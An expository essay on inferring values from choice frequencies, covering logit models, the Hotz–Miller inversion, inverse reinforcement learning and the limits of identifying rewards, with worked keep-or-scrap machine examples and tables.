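# Recovering values from choice probabilities, and how fragile the recovered preferences are

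## What does it mean to infer values from how often people choose?

People rarely put numbers on what they want, but many of their choices are recorded, and several fields have developed methods for inferring preferences from these records. Economists use these methods to predict how drivers will respond to a tax, for example, and AI developers use them to train language models on human judgments. Most of the methods assume that people choose partly at random but choose better options more often. If so, how often people choose one option over another is evidence of both which one they prefer and how strongly they prefer it.

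Suppose a commuter takes the train to work on 75 mornings out of 100 and the bus on the other 25. Her choice of the train on a single morning would show only that it seemed better to her that day, not how much better. The full 100 mornings are more informative because they show how often chance events, such as rain, a delay on the line or a friend going the same way, lead her to take the bus. If she only slightly preferred the train, small events like these would change her choice almost half the time. Only a rare and large event would do so if her preference were strong. How often she takes the bus therefore measures how strongly she prefers the train, relative to the size of the chance events.

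The method needs some of this randomness. If she had taken the train every morning, an observer would know she prefers it but have very little idea by how much.

### Value plus shock

The random utility model is the standard way to make this precise. Each option has a value, which stays the same from one choice to the next, and a shock, which varies. The chooser sees both, adds them, and takes the option with the larger sum, while the observer sees only the choice.

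The idea comes from psychology. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) showed how to turn the proportion of judgments that favour one handwriting specimen over another into a distance between them on a scale of excellence. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula that most people use today from assumptions about the choice probabilities themselves. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula from a theory in which people maximise their own payoff, work that later won him a Nobel prize.

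These researchers disagreed about where the randomness comes from. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychologists took individual behaviour to be random in itself, while McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to factors the analyst cannot see. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, but under McFadden's, the bus was the better option for the commuter on those 25 mornings.

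### From a frequency to a number

Calculating probabilities from values requires an assumption about how the shocks vary. The logit model assumes that they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. In the distribution's simplest form, a shock falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Thurstone used the normal distribution, but the Gumbel makes the algebra unusually easy.

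Write d for the value of the train minus the value of the bus. The commuter takes the train whenever the bus's shock is smaller than the train's shock plus d. Suppose that the train's shock on some morning is x. The bus's shock then falls below x + d with probability exp(−e^(−x−d)). To get the overall probability of the train, average this over every possible x, weighting each by its Gumbel density, e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)). Substituting u = e^(−x) turns the average into a simple integral over u from zero to infinity:

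P(train) = ∫ e^(−u(1 + e^(−d))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logit rule for two options. It is an example of a link function, meaning a function that turns a value difference into a choice probability, and it is easy to run in reverse. The odds of the train, P/(1−P), equal e^d. Taking logarithms gives

d = ln(P / (1 − P))

which is the log-odds. For the commuter the odds are 3 to 1, so the train is better by ln 3 = 1.10. A 50–50 split would mean no difference at all. A commuter who took the train 90% of the time would have a difference of 2.20, twice as large, and at 99% it would be 4.60.

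Statisticians call the same rule for comparing two items the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who proposed it in 1952. Each item gets a score, and the formula above converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. The items can be chess players, wines, or chatbot answers.

With more than two options the logit rule becomes the softmax. Writing v(a) for the value of option a, and σ for the scale of the shocks,

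P(a) = e^(v(a)/σ) / Σ e^(v(b)/σ)

where the sum runs over all the options b. The scale σ is proportional to the standard deviation of the shocks, and the two-option calculation above simply set it to 1. As σ shrinks towards zero, the best option takes all the probability. As σ grows, the options approach equal shares, whatever their values.

Under the softmax, the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available. If the commuter buys a bicycle and rides it on a fifth of mornings, the formula implies 60% train, 20% bus and 20% bicycle, with train and bus still at 3 to 1. This is often unrealistic. According to the Academy's account, the ratio is likely to change when a close substitute for one of the options becomes available. A second bus line, for example, would presumably take most of its riders from the first. The property comes with the assumption about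 the shocks. Train (2012), in *Logit*, notes that Gumbel shocks lead to the logit formula and that, as McFadden showed, the formula also implies Gumbel shocks.

McFadden had an early chance to test whether values recovered in this way predict behaviour, which he later described in Access Magazine. In the early 1970s San Francisco was building a new rail system, BART, and the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers before it opened, estimated how they weighed factors such as cost and time, and forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. That is impressive, since nobody in the survey had yet been able to choose BART. But McFadden himself says the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. A forecast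 of the total can therefore be accurate even when the underlying values contain errors, as long as the errors roughly cancel.

### Two things that frequencies leave open

The commuter's figure of 1.10 is the difference between the values of the train and the bus. Her choices don't reveal the level of either value, so she might love both options or hate both. Suppose she comes to dislike commuting in general, and both values fall by 5. Each sum of value and shock also falls by 5, so the larger sum stays larger and she still takes the train on 75% of mornings. An observer could learn more only by watching her choose between commuting and something else, such as working from home, and even that would reveal only another difference. Researchers usually set one option's value to zero. Thurstone did this with his specimens, and was clear that the zero point was arbitrary.

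The unit is just as arbitrary, because multiplying both values and the shocks by ten leaves every choice the same. The choice frequency determines only the value difference divided by σ, the scale of the shocks, so the commuter's preference is that the train is better by 1.10 times that scale. Setting σ to 1 fixes the unit, which is harmless as long as the spread of the shocks is the same everywhere.

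Assuming that choices are equally noisy is riskier when comparing recovered values across people or situations. Two commuters might both take the train 75% of the time, but one could care far more about the difference between the train and the alternative if his mornings are also far more chaotic. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) imagined several hundred judges comparing three specimens of handwriting, A, B and C, in increasing order of quality. The judges disagree more about B than about A, and more again about C, with the spread of opinion growing by half at each step. In his example, 71% of judgments favour B over A and 71% favour C over B, even though the gap in quality between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. The percentages match because the greater disagreement offsets the larger gap. Thurstone thought that equal spreads were a reasonable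 assumption for lifted weights, which look alike, but a doubtful one for pieces of English composition.

Prices can sometimes supply a better unit. Suppose the train fare goes up by $2 and the commuter's split moves from 75–25 to 50–50. The $2 has cancelled the train's advantage, so the advantage was worth $2 to her. This works only if the fare rise changed nothing else, including the spread of the shocks. It also doesn't determine the zero point.

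### Choices that affect later choices

In the examples so far, taking the train on Monday does not change what the commuter faces on Tuesday. Many choices do affect later ones, and people making them weigh the future along with the present. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a framework that economists and machine-learning researchers both use for these problems, the Markov decision process.

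A workshop owner looks at her machine once a year and decides whether to keep it or scrap it. The *state*, s, is the machine's condition, either sound or worn. The *action*, a, is to keep or to scrap. The *transition probability*, p(s′|s,a), is the chance that the machine will be in state s′ next year, given its current state and her action. If she keeps a sound machine, it has a one in two chance of being worn next year. If she keeps a worn one, she has to overhaul it, and it is certain to be sound next year. The *reward*, r(s,a), is the payoff from an action in the current year only. Keeping a sound machine earns her 0.5. Keeping a worn one loses her 0.5, because the overhaul costs more than the machine brings in. Scrapping pays 0, and no further payoffs follow. The *discount factor*, β = 0.8, is the weight she gives to a payoff one year away compared with the same payoff today.

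The *value* of an action is its reward plus the discounted payoff that she can expect from everything that follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over next year's possible states. V(s) is the value of a state: what she can expect from it on average, before she sees that year's shocks, if she chooses as well as she can from then on. In the logit model with σ = 1 and shocks that average zero, V(s) equals the logarithm of the sum of e^(Q(s,a)) over the available actions. Q depends on V and V depends on Q, so one has to solve for both together. For this machine, V is 2.00 when it is sound and 1.39 when it is worn. Scrapping has a value of 0 in both states, and keeping works out as follows.

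| State of the machine | Reward for keeping | Value of keeping | Probability of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 | 1.86 | 86.5% |
| Worn | −0.5 | 1.10 | 75.0% |

The second row shows why the distinction between reward and value matters. The owner keeps a worn machine 75% of the time, as often as the commuter takes the train, so the log-odds are again 1.10. She loses 0.5 in the year of the overhaul, but accepts the loss because a sound machine next year is worth 2.00 to her, or 1.60 after discounting. An observer who took the 1.10 for this year's payoff would wrongly conclude that worn machines make money.

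In a sequential problem, the log-odds measure differences in Q, which combines immediate reward with expected future value. The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proved in 1993 that one can recover these differences from choice probabilities under much more general assumptions about the shocks, but separating the immediate reward from future value requires more information.

Rawat and Rust explain that without shocks, the best plan in a problem of this kind almost always picks a single action in each state. Two owners with identical worn machines would then have to do the same thing, but in real data many people act differently in what looks like the same situation. The shocks allow for this by adding a part of the payoff that only the chooser sees.

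### Who does this

Three groups of researchers rely on this inversion. Structural econometricians recover preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. A model of Danish car owners' preferences implied that lowering this tax and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Machine learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations, usually so that a machine can learn to pursue it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. AI developers do something similar when they train a reward model, a network that scores another model's outputs. People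 compare pairs of answers, the developers adjust the network until its scores fit those comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, and the scores guide the training of the model that wrote the answers.

The econometric and machine-learning versions developed separately and explain randomness differently. Econometricians attribute it to shocks that the observer cannot see. In the most common form of inverse reinforcement learning, the chooser gets a bonus for varied behaviour, measured by entropy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with Gumbel shocks of the standard size and a matching bonus, the two accounts produce the same values and the same softmax probabilities. An observer who has only records of states and choices therefore cannot tell whether a person is responding to unseen circumstances or likes variety.

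## How are choice probabilities turned into value differences?

In the machine example, we started with the owner's rewards, solved for the values, and applied the softmax to get the probability of each action. An economist with a record of past decisions has to work backwards, inferring the rewards from the choices. Until the early 1990s, economists usually did this by trial and error. They guessed the rewards, solved the owner's whole problem under that guess, compared the predicted choices with the recorded ones, then adjusted the guess and solved the whole problem again.

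The best-known version is the nested fixed point algorithm, which John Rust developed in the 1980s to study how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace the engines in the fleet of buses he maintained. Rawat and Rust describe it as one loop inside another. The outer loop searches over the unknown parameters of the reward, such as the cost of running an engine with high mileage. For each candidate, the inner loop solves the equations that relate Q and V. The solution is called a "fixed point" because putting it into the equations returns the same numbers. Researchers typically use a fast method for the inner loop, but the work in each step grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes each step take about eight times as long.

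Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, argued that this computational burden kept economists to the simplest models and discouraged them from trying alternatives. This mattered because earlier work on job search had found that the estimates were very sensitive to the details of the model. Hotz and Miller proposed skipping the inner loop. If people behave as the model assumes, they have already solved the problem, and an observer can infer parts of the solution from how often they choose each action in each state.

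### Why the inversion works

For a given state and distribution of shocks, each set of value differences between the actions produces one set of choice probabilities. Hotz and Miller's Proposition 1 is that two different sets of value differences never produce the same probabilities. An observer who knows the probabilities and the distribution of the shocks can therefore work back to the value differences.

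With two actions, the owner keeps her machine whenever the shock to scrapping exceeds the shock to keeping by less than d, where d is the value of keeping minus the value of scrapping. The probability that she keeps it always rises with d, so each probability corresponds to exactly one d.

With three or more actions, two sets of values that differ relative to scrapping must give different probabilities, as long as the shocks vary enough that some choices are always close calls. Consider the group of actions whose values rise the most, relative to scrapping, between the first set and the second. (If no other action gains on scrapping, the group includes scrapping itself.) Every action in the group becomes more attractive relative to every action outside it, so some choices move into the group and none move out. The group's total probability therefore rises.

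Hotz and Miller's proof uses calculus. When the value of one action rises, its probability rises by as much as the other actions' probabilities fall in total. The baseline action's probability is always among those that fall, so the change in the action's own probability is larger than the combined change in the other non-baseline actions' probabilities. The matrix of these effects therefore has an inverse, which makes the map invertible close to any given point. Their extension to all points contains a mistake. The mean value theorem guarantees a zero slope only along the line joining two points, but they treat the slope as zero in every direction. The result still holds because the argument in the previous paragraph doesn't use this step.

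The inverse does not always have a formula. With normal shocks, for example, a computer usually has to find it numerically.

### The formulas for the logit model

With Gumbel shocks the inverse takes two lines of algebra. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and set the scale of the shocks to 1. The softmax rule is

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)) / Σ e^(Q(s,b))

Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

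Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = ln [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)]

This is the log-odds formula from the commuter example, with Q in place of the value of a single trip.

The second formula gives the value of the state itself. For shocks that average zero, V(s) is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax rule, so the sum equals e^(V(s)). The rule then becomes π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which rearranges to

V(s) = Q(s,a) − ln π(a|s)

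An action's value plus its average shock when chosen adds up to the same total for every action, including actions that people rarely take. People take an unattractive action only when its shock is unusually favourable, so its larger average shock offsets its lower value. *Hotz-Miller approach*, a set of teaching notes from Caltech, shows that when someone chooses action a, the shock to a averages −ln π(a|s), plus a constant of about 0.577 if the shocks have not been centred on zero. With centred shocks, the average is 3.91 for an action with a probability of 2% and 0.02 for one with a probability of 98%.

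The second formula also supplies next year's value, the part of Q that required the inner loop:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) [Q(s′,b) − ln π(b|s′)]

Here b can be any action available next year. The best choice is an action whose value the observer already knows.

### The keep-or-scrap example

Suppose the workshop owner has a different machine, which is either new or old and can't be restored by an overhaul. If she keeps a new machine, it is equally likely to be new or old next year. An old one stays old. Scrapping has a value of 0 and ends the problem. Her discount factor is 0.9. Her rewards are unknown, but in records from many identical machines, she scraps a new machine 2% of the time and an old one 40% of the time.

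Because scrapping has a value of 0, the value of each state is −ln π(scrap|s), so V(new) = −ln 0.02 = 3.91 and V(old) = −ln 0.40 = 0.92. The value of keeping is the log-odds of keeping, which is ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 for a new machine and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 for an old one. The last step is to subtract the discounted future value, which is 0.9 × (½ × 3.91 + ½ × 0.92) = 2.17 for a new machine and 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.82 for an old one.

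| State of the machine | Probability of scrapping | Value of the state, V | Value of keeping, Q | Discounted future | Reward for keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2% | 3.91 | 3.89 | 2.17 | 1.72 |
| Old | 40% | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.82 | −0.42 |

The calculation uses only two observed frequencies, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the assumption that scrapping is worth 0. It involves no search or repeated solving.

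In the last row, the owner keeps an old machine 60% of the time, even though she loses 0.42 in every year she keeps it and it will never improve. In the model, this happens because she sees each year's shocks before deciding and can then keep or scrap the machine, whichever suits the circumstances. Having that choice next year is worth 0.92 to her, or 0.82 after discounting, which is more than the 0.42 she loses by waiting.

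The calculation is this short because scrapping is what Hotz and Miller call a terminating action, one that rules out any further choices. Its value contains no unknown future, so the observer needs the choice probabilities for next year only. Zurcher had no such action, because a bus with a new engine goes back on the road and will eventually need another. In that case the observer can average the second formula over all the actions, weighting each by its probability:

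V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − ln π(a|s) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

Each state has one such equation. Once the observer fills in the probabilities, the equations are all linear in V, so standard methods can solve them together. For problems with too many states to solve this way, the Caltech notes describe simulating many possible futures from the estimated probabilities, adding up the discounted payoffs along each one, and averaging the totals.

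### The two-stage estimator

Economists observe choice frequencies rather than exact probabilities, and they usually want a few interpretable parameters instead of a separate reward for every state. Hotz and Miller's estimator therefore has two stages. In the first, the economist counts how often people chose each action in each state and which state came next. In the second, the economist writes the reward as a function of a few unknown parameters, uses the counts to calculate future values, and finds the parameters whose predicted choices best fit the recorded ones. Rawat and Rust show that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as mileage or price, the most computationally demanding part of the calculation is done only once, and fitting the weights is then no harder than fitting an ordinary logit model.

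Hotz and Miller prove that the estimates converge on the true parameters as the sample grows, with errors that shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The proof assumes that the economist observes everything that affects the decision apart from the shocks, and that no common event, such as a recession, shifts everyone's choices at once. It also requires data on the choices people make in every situation they might later face, and the two-stage estimator performs poorly when some states have few or no observations. The nested fixed point method can in principle work with records of only the first few years, because it uses the model to predict later choices. The two-stage estimator is also less precise than the nested fixed point method, because noise in the counts carries over into the second stage.

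The shortcut avoids solving the owner's problem when estimating her rewards, but predicting what she would do under new conditions usually still requires solving it. Suppose the government offers a bounty of 1 for every scrapped machine. If the offer is for this year only, next year's values don't change, so the log-odds formula is enough, and the probability of scrapping an old machine rises from 40% to 64%. If the offer is permanent, keeping the machine also becomes more attractive, because the owner can collect the bounty later. The observed frequencies were recorded without a bounty, so they can't be used to calculate the new future values. Solving the problem again with the recovered rewards gives a probability of only 45%.

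### Contraception and sterilisation

Hotz and Miller tested the method on married couples' decisions about birth control. Each year, a couple in their model chooses between no contraception, a temporary method such as the pill, and sterilisation. Couples get some benefit from their children, pay the costs of raising them, and spend the rest of their income on themselves. Both the benefits and the costs can depend on the children's ages, so a state has to include every child's age as well as both parents' ages and education. There were far too many possible states for the nested fixed point.

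The model treats sterilisation as irreversible and fully effective, so it plays the same role here as scrapping. Hotz and Miller therefore needed each couple's choice probabilities in only two future situations, next year with a new baby and next year without one. Few couples had identical histories, so they estimated these probabilities by averaging over similar couples, giving more weight to the closest matches.

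The data came from the National Fertility Survey, which interviewed white American couples in 1970 and again at the start of 1976. The sample contained 2,088 couples and 10,257 "couple-years", meaning years in which a couple could still have children. In a typical year, 18% used no contraception, 74% used a temporary method and 8% chose sterilisation. The sterilisation rate rose from 0.8% among couples with no children to 15.7% among those with four.

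The estimates closest to the choice probabilities were precise, and correcting them for first-stage noise made almost no difference. They also showed why it matters to separate current payoffs from future consequences. A couple was 9.8% more likely to use no contraception when the wife was a year older. In the model, current payoffs pushed couples towards more protection as wives aged, but this was outweighed by the falling chance of pregnancy, which made going without contraception less risky. Someone looking only at behaviour could wrongly conclude that older couples were keener to have a child.

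The first application of the inversion described behaviour well but did not recover credible preferences. Hotz and Miller estimated three versions of the benefits and costs of children, and a statistical test rejected all three. The p-value was 0.003 for the most flexible version and below one in a trillion for the other two. The estimated yearly cost of a child was implausibly low. The estimates of the discount factor were −0.72, 0.05 and 0.65. None was statistically distinguishable from zero, and a discount factor of zero would mean that couples ignored the future. Hotz and Miller also tried other versions, but none passed. They blamed the complicated equations linking the well-estimated quantities to the preferences, and noted that the method itself was not directly at fault. That seems fair, since a slower method would probably have rejected the same simple models if it had been practical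 to run.

### The same equations in inverse reinforcement learning

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the softmax through the entropy bonus. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the chooser directly picks her probabilities q(a) in each state to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σ q(a) ln q(a)

The first sum is the average value of her action. The second, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which is zero if she always does the same thing and largest if all actions are equally likely. At the best set of probabilities, she cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so Q(s,a) − ln q(a) must be the same for every action. Therefore q(a) is proportional to e^(Q(s,a)), which is the softmax. Kang shows that substituting these probabilities back into the expression gives ln Σ e^(Q(s,a)), the same V(s) as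 in the logit model.

The inversion formulas therefore stay the same, and only the meaning of −ln π(a|s) changes. In the econometric version it is the average shock when someone chooses action a, and in the entropy version it is that action's contribution to the bonus for variety.

This difference in meaning can greatly affect how the results should be used. Suppose a device takes over the decision about the old machine and each year keeps it at random with a probability of 60%. If the owner values variety for its own sake, she loses nothing, and her position is still worth 0.92. If she was responding to circumstances that the device can't see, the device is no more likely to keep the machine when the shocks favour keeping it. She is then left with only the stream of losses, worth −0.55, and would do better to scrap the machine immediately. An AI system that copies the owner's frequencies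 without seeing what she saw is in the same position as this device.

Rawat and Rust find the preference for variety hard to justify as a description of people, because it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own decisions. They cite one possible justification from Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015), who derive the softmax from the effort of gathering information before choosing. But that model covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would require tracking what the chooser has learned so far.

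Like the equations, the algorithms match. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the nested fixed point and a standard form of maximum-entropy learning adjust the weights in exactly the same way. Both change the weights to reduce the difference between how much of each feature appears in the recorded behaviour and how much appears in the model's behaviour. Both also solve the full problem at every step. Hotz and Miller's method instead approximates that solution with the value of continuing to act with the observed probabilities. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed in 2002 that feeding the model's predicted probabilities back in and repeating the estimate can refine the approximation. If the first estimate is close enough to the truth, the repeated estimates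 converge on the nested fixed point's answer.

Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, introduced the shortcut to machine learning. The large matrix in the linear equations for V depends only on the choice and transition probabilities, so their algorithm inverts it once and reuses the result for every candidate reward. On standard test problems, such as finding a route across a grid with obstacles, the algorithm ran up to five times as fast as maximum-entropy learning and recovered rewards of similar quality. However, it needs enough demonstrations to estimate the choice probabilities well.

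### A classifier and a few regressions

Counting works when there are a few hundred states, but not when each state is a medical history or camera image that never occurs twice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) replaces both stages with standard machine-learning tools. A classifier learns to predict the action from the state, and its predicted probabilities replace the counts. A series of regressions then replaces the linear equations.

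A revised version of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2026), calls the method GenPQR. It starts from a curious fact: one can always explain behaviour perfectly by declaring the reward of each action to be ln π(a|s). For the machine, this would mean that scrapping a new one costs the owner 3.91, which contradicts the assumption that scrapping is worth 0. The regressions correct for this. In the simplest case there is an anchor action, a₀, whose reward is known to be zero in every state, and the method looks for a function F that satisfies

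F(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) F(s′,a₀)

The reward is then F(s,a) − F(s,a₀). With scrapping as the anchor action a₀, F(new, scrap) is ln 0.02 = −3.91, because there is no future value after scrapping. F(new, keep) is ln 0.98 minus the discounted future value of 2.17, or −2.19. The reward for keeping in the new state is therefore −2.19 − (−3.91) = 1.72, the same as before.

The algorithm estimates F from data, starting with a guess of zero everywhere. For each recorded step, it adds the classifier's log-probability for the chosen action to the discounted current guess of F for the anchor action in the next state. It then regresses these totals on the states and actions to get a better guess, and repeats. It doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities because it uses the recorded next states instead. The logarithm becomes unstable when a probability is close to zero, so the experiments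 limited the classifier's predictions to between 1% and 99%.

The experiments used simulated choosers with known rewards, so the error in the recovered rewards could be measured. The main comparison was with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that also relies on an anchor action but learns about the future only from the times that action was taken. GenPQR uses all the data, which helped most when data were scarce. With 200 recorded sequences of ten decisions, and the anchor action making up 16% of choices, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 sequences and an anchor share of 25%, it was 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. When the number of available actions grew to 40, making each one rarer, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

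GenPQR also did better than maximum-entropy learning, with an error of 0.37 against 1.17 in its best configuration. However, the experiment scored maximum-entropy learning's estimates of Q as if they were estimates of reward. Q also includes expected future rewards, so the comparison is less informative. The simulated choosers also followed the softmax rule exactly, so none of these results show how well GenPQR would work on people.

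A comparison between two versions of GenPQR may be the most useful result for anyone applying the method. Both used the same type of classifier and predicted new choices equally well. They differed only in the regression step, where one used a neural network and the other used decision trees. The error in the recovered rewards was 0.37 with the neural network and 1.07 with the decision trees, a nearly threefold difference that could not be detected from how well each version predicted choices.

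## When do value differences determine rewards?

The two versions of GenPQR predicted choices equally well but disagreed about the rewards. Better estimation could narrow that gap, but even exact knowledge of every choice probability would not determine the rewards, because many different sets of rewards produce the same probabilities.

The commuter example had a mild version of this problem because her choices did not determine the level of her values. With several states, each has its own unknown level, and these levels matter more because today's action affects which state comes next.

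*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) explains the problem by counting unknowns and independent data. With A actions and X states, there are AX unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the data supply only (A − 1)X independent numbers, which is X too few. The workshop owner's machine has four rewards (keeping and scrapping, when new and when old) but only two observed scrapping rates. Assuming that scrapping is worth 0 in both states supplied the two missing numbers.

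The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that if the observer knows the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, the transition probabilities and the reward of an anchor action in every state, the choice probabilities determine all the other rewards. The observer can estimate the transition probabilities from records of past states, but usually has to assume the other three. A bad assumption is hard to detect from the data. Abbring and Daljord (2018) point out in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the model can fit any set of choice probabilities perfectly, whatever discount factor the researcher picks.

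### Many rewards, one behaviour

Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the rewards to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over next year's possible states, given this year's state and action. (Once the machine is scrapped, h is zero.) This is like charging the owner h(s) this year and promising her h(s′) next year. But next year she also has to pay h(s′), which cancels what she receives. Over her whole plan, only the initial charge of h(s) remains, and she owes it whatever she does.

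The value of every action in state s therefore falls by the same amount, h(s), so the differences between the actions' values stay the same, and so do the softmax probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call this change reward shaping, and use it to give a learning system helpful intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best.

No other change to the rewards leaves behaviour the same. If two sets of rewards produce the same probabilities, they produce the same log-odds, so their Q values can differ only by an amount h(s) that is the same for every action in the state. The state values V then differ by h(s) too. Since the reward is Q minus the discounted future value, the rewards must differ by β E[h(s′)] − h(s).

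Setting h equal to V gives an extreme case. The new reward is then Q(s,a) − V(s), which equals ln π(a|s), the reward that GenPQR starts from. Under it, the owner's reward for keeping a machine is −0.02 when it is new and −0.51 when it is old. Every state has a value of zero, so she has no reason to think ahead. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, but a reward built this way would fit any behaviour perfectly, because it only restates how often she takes each action.

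### What a wrong anchor costs

Suppose a dealer pays for new machines, so that scrapping one is worth 2 instead of 0, while scrapping an old machine is still worth 0. The owner scraps 2% of new machines and 40% of old ones, as before. The value of having a new machine is now 2 − ln 0.02 = 5.91, and the value of keeping it is 2 + ln(0.98/0.02) = 5.89. The discounted future value is 0.9 × (½ × 5.91 + ½ × 0.92) = 3.07, so the reward for keeping a new machine is 2.82. The same choices implied a reward of 1.72 when scrapping a new machine was worth 0.

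As long as nothing changes, it makes no difference which of these rewards is right. Suppose machines start to wear out faster, so that every new machine the owner keeps is old a year later. To predict her response, the observer has to solve her problem again with the new transition probabilities. If scrapping a new machine is worth 0, she will scrap 7.3% of them. If it is worth 2, she will scrap 16.2%. The reward ln π predicts that she will go on scrapping 2%, because it gives every future state the same value.

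The predictions differ because owners keep a new machine partly for the chance of still having a new one next year, and faster wear removes that chance. Losing it lowers the value of keeping by 1.35 if scrapping a new machine is worth 0, but by 2.25 if the owner could have sold the machine to the dealer next year. The model could produce any prediction between 0% and 100%, depending on the dealer's price assumed.

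An observer who knows only that scrapping a new machine is worth between 0 and 2 can still narrow the answer to between 7.3% and 16.2%. Kalouptsidi and Souza-Rodrigues, with Yuichi Kitamura and Lucas Lima, have developed methods for calculating such ranges in larger models.

Kang describes the anchor assumption as a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. That is correct, but the choice of anchor is more than a matter of convenience, because the assumption can be false. Assuming that scrapping is worth 0 in every state, for example, implies that a dealer would pay no more for a new machine than for an old one, which is often untrue. Kalouptsidi's earlier work on shipping found that the prices of new ships and of ships sold for demolition both varied dramatically with market conditions.

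### Which predictions survive

Economists call a prediction *identified* if every set of rewards that fits the data gives the same answer. A prediction can be identified even when the rewards are not. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out when this happens. They start from the fact that the choices determine the difference between the present value of always taking one action and that of always taking another. In the machine example, leaving shocks aside, keeping a new machine for ever is worth 0.30 less than scrapping it at once, whether scrapping it is worth 0 or 2. A prediction is identified if it depends on the rewards only through differences like this one.

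| Change to be predicted | Do past choices determine the response? |
|---|---|
| Add a known amount to any reward | Yes |
| Multiply all rewards by the same number | Yes |
| Remove an action, with the states and transitions unchanged | Yes |
| Change one action's rewards by a percentage | No |
| Give one group another group's reward for a single action | No |
| Change the transition probabilities or the discount factor | Only in special cases |

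A new action can be added only if its rewards and transitions are suitable mixtures of those of existing actions. The scrappage bounty of 1 falls in the first row of the table, so the forecasts for it hold whichever anchor is right.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated firm to show why a fixed subsidy is safe and a percentage subsidy is not. Each year the firm decides whether to be active in a market. It pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost each year it operates, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. The researcher knows the firm's exact choice probabilities, how demand evolves and the profit before fixed costs, but needs one more assumption. Researchers commonly set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero, though neither is zero in this simulation.

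| | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Yearly fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entry when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

If the model assumes no scrap value, only a negative entry cost can explain the firm's willingness to enter. Cutting a negative cost by 10% acts as a tax, so the model predicts less entry. If the model instead assumes no fixed cost, operating looks so profitable that it takes an enormous scrap value to explain why the firm ever leaves and an enormous entry cost to explain why it ever stays out. A 10% cut in that entry cost is a huge subsidy. The true gain from the cut to a firm outside the market when demand is low is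 5.5, but the first model puts it at −0.3 and the second at 89.8.

The same models correctly predict what happens if the pattern of demand changes, even though this changes the transition probabilities. The researcher has measured how profits depend on demand, so the unknown rewards don't affect the prediction. Most published forecasts of this type rely on similar structure, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that these forecasts are identified if the assumed structure is correct.

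A study of American farmland in the same paper shows that the problem also arises with real data. An earlier model by Scott assumed that leaving land out of crops had no cost or benefit beyond the measured returns. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested this by using the resale prices of fields to measure V, the value of being in a given state. If V is known, the rewards can be recovered without an anchor. The assumption failed the test, and taking a field out of crops appeared to cost about $2,380 an acre on average. The corrected and uncorrected models predicted the same land-use response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertilizer tax might cause.

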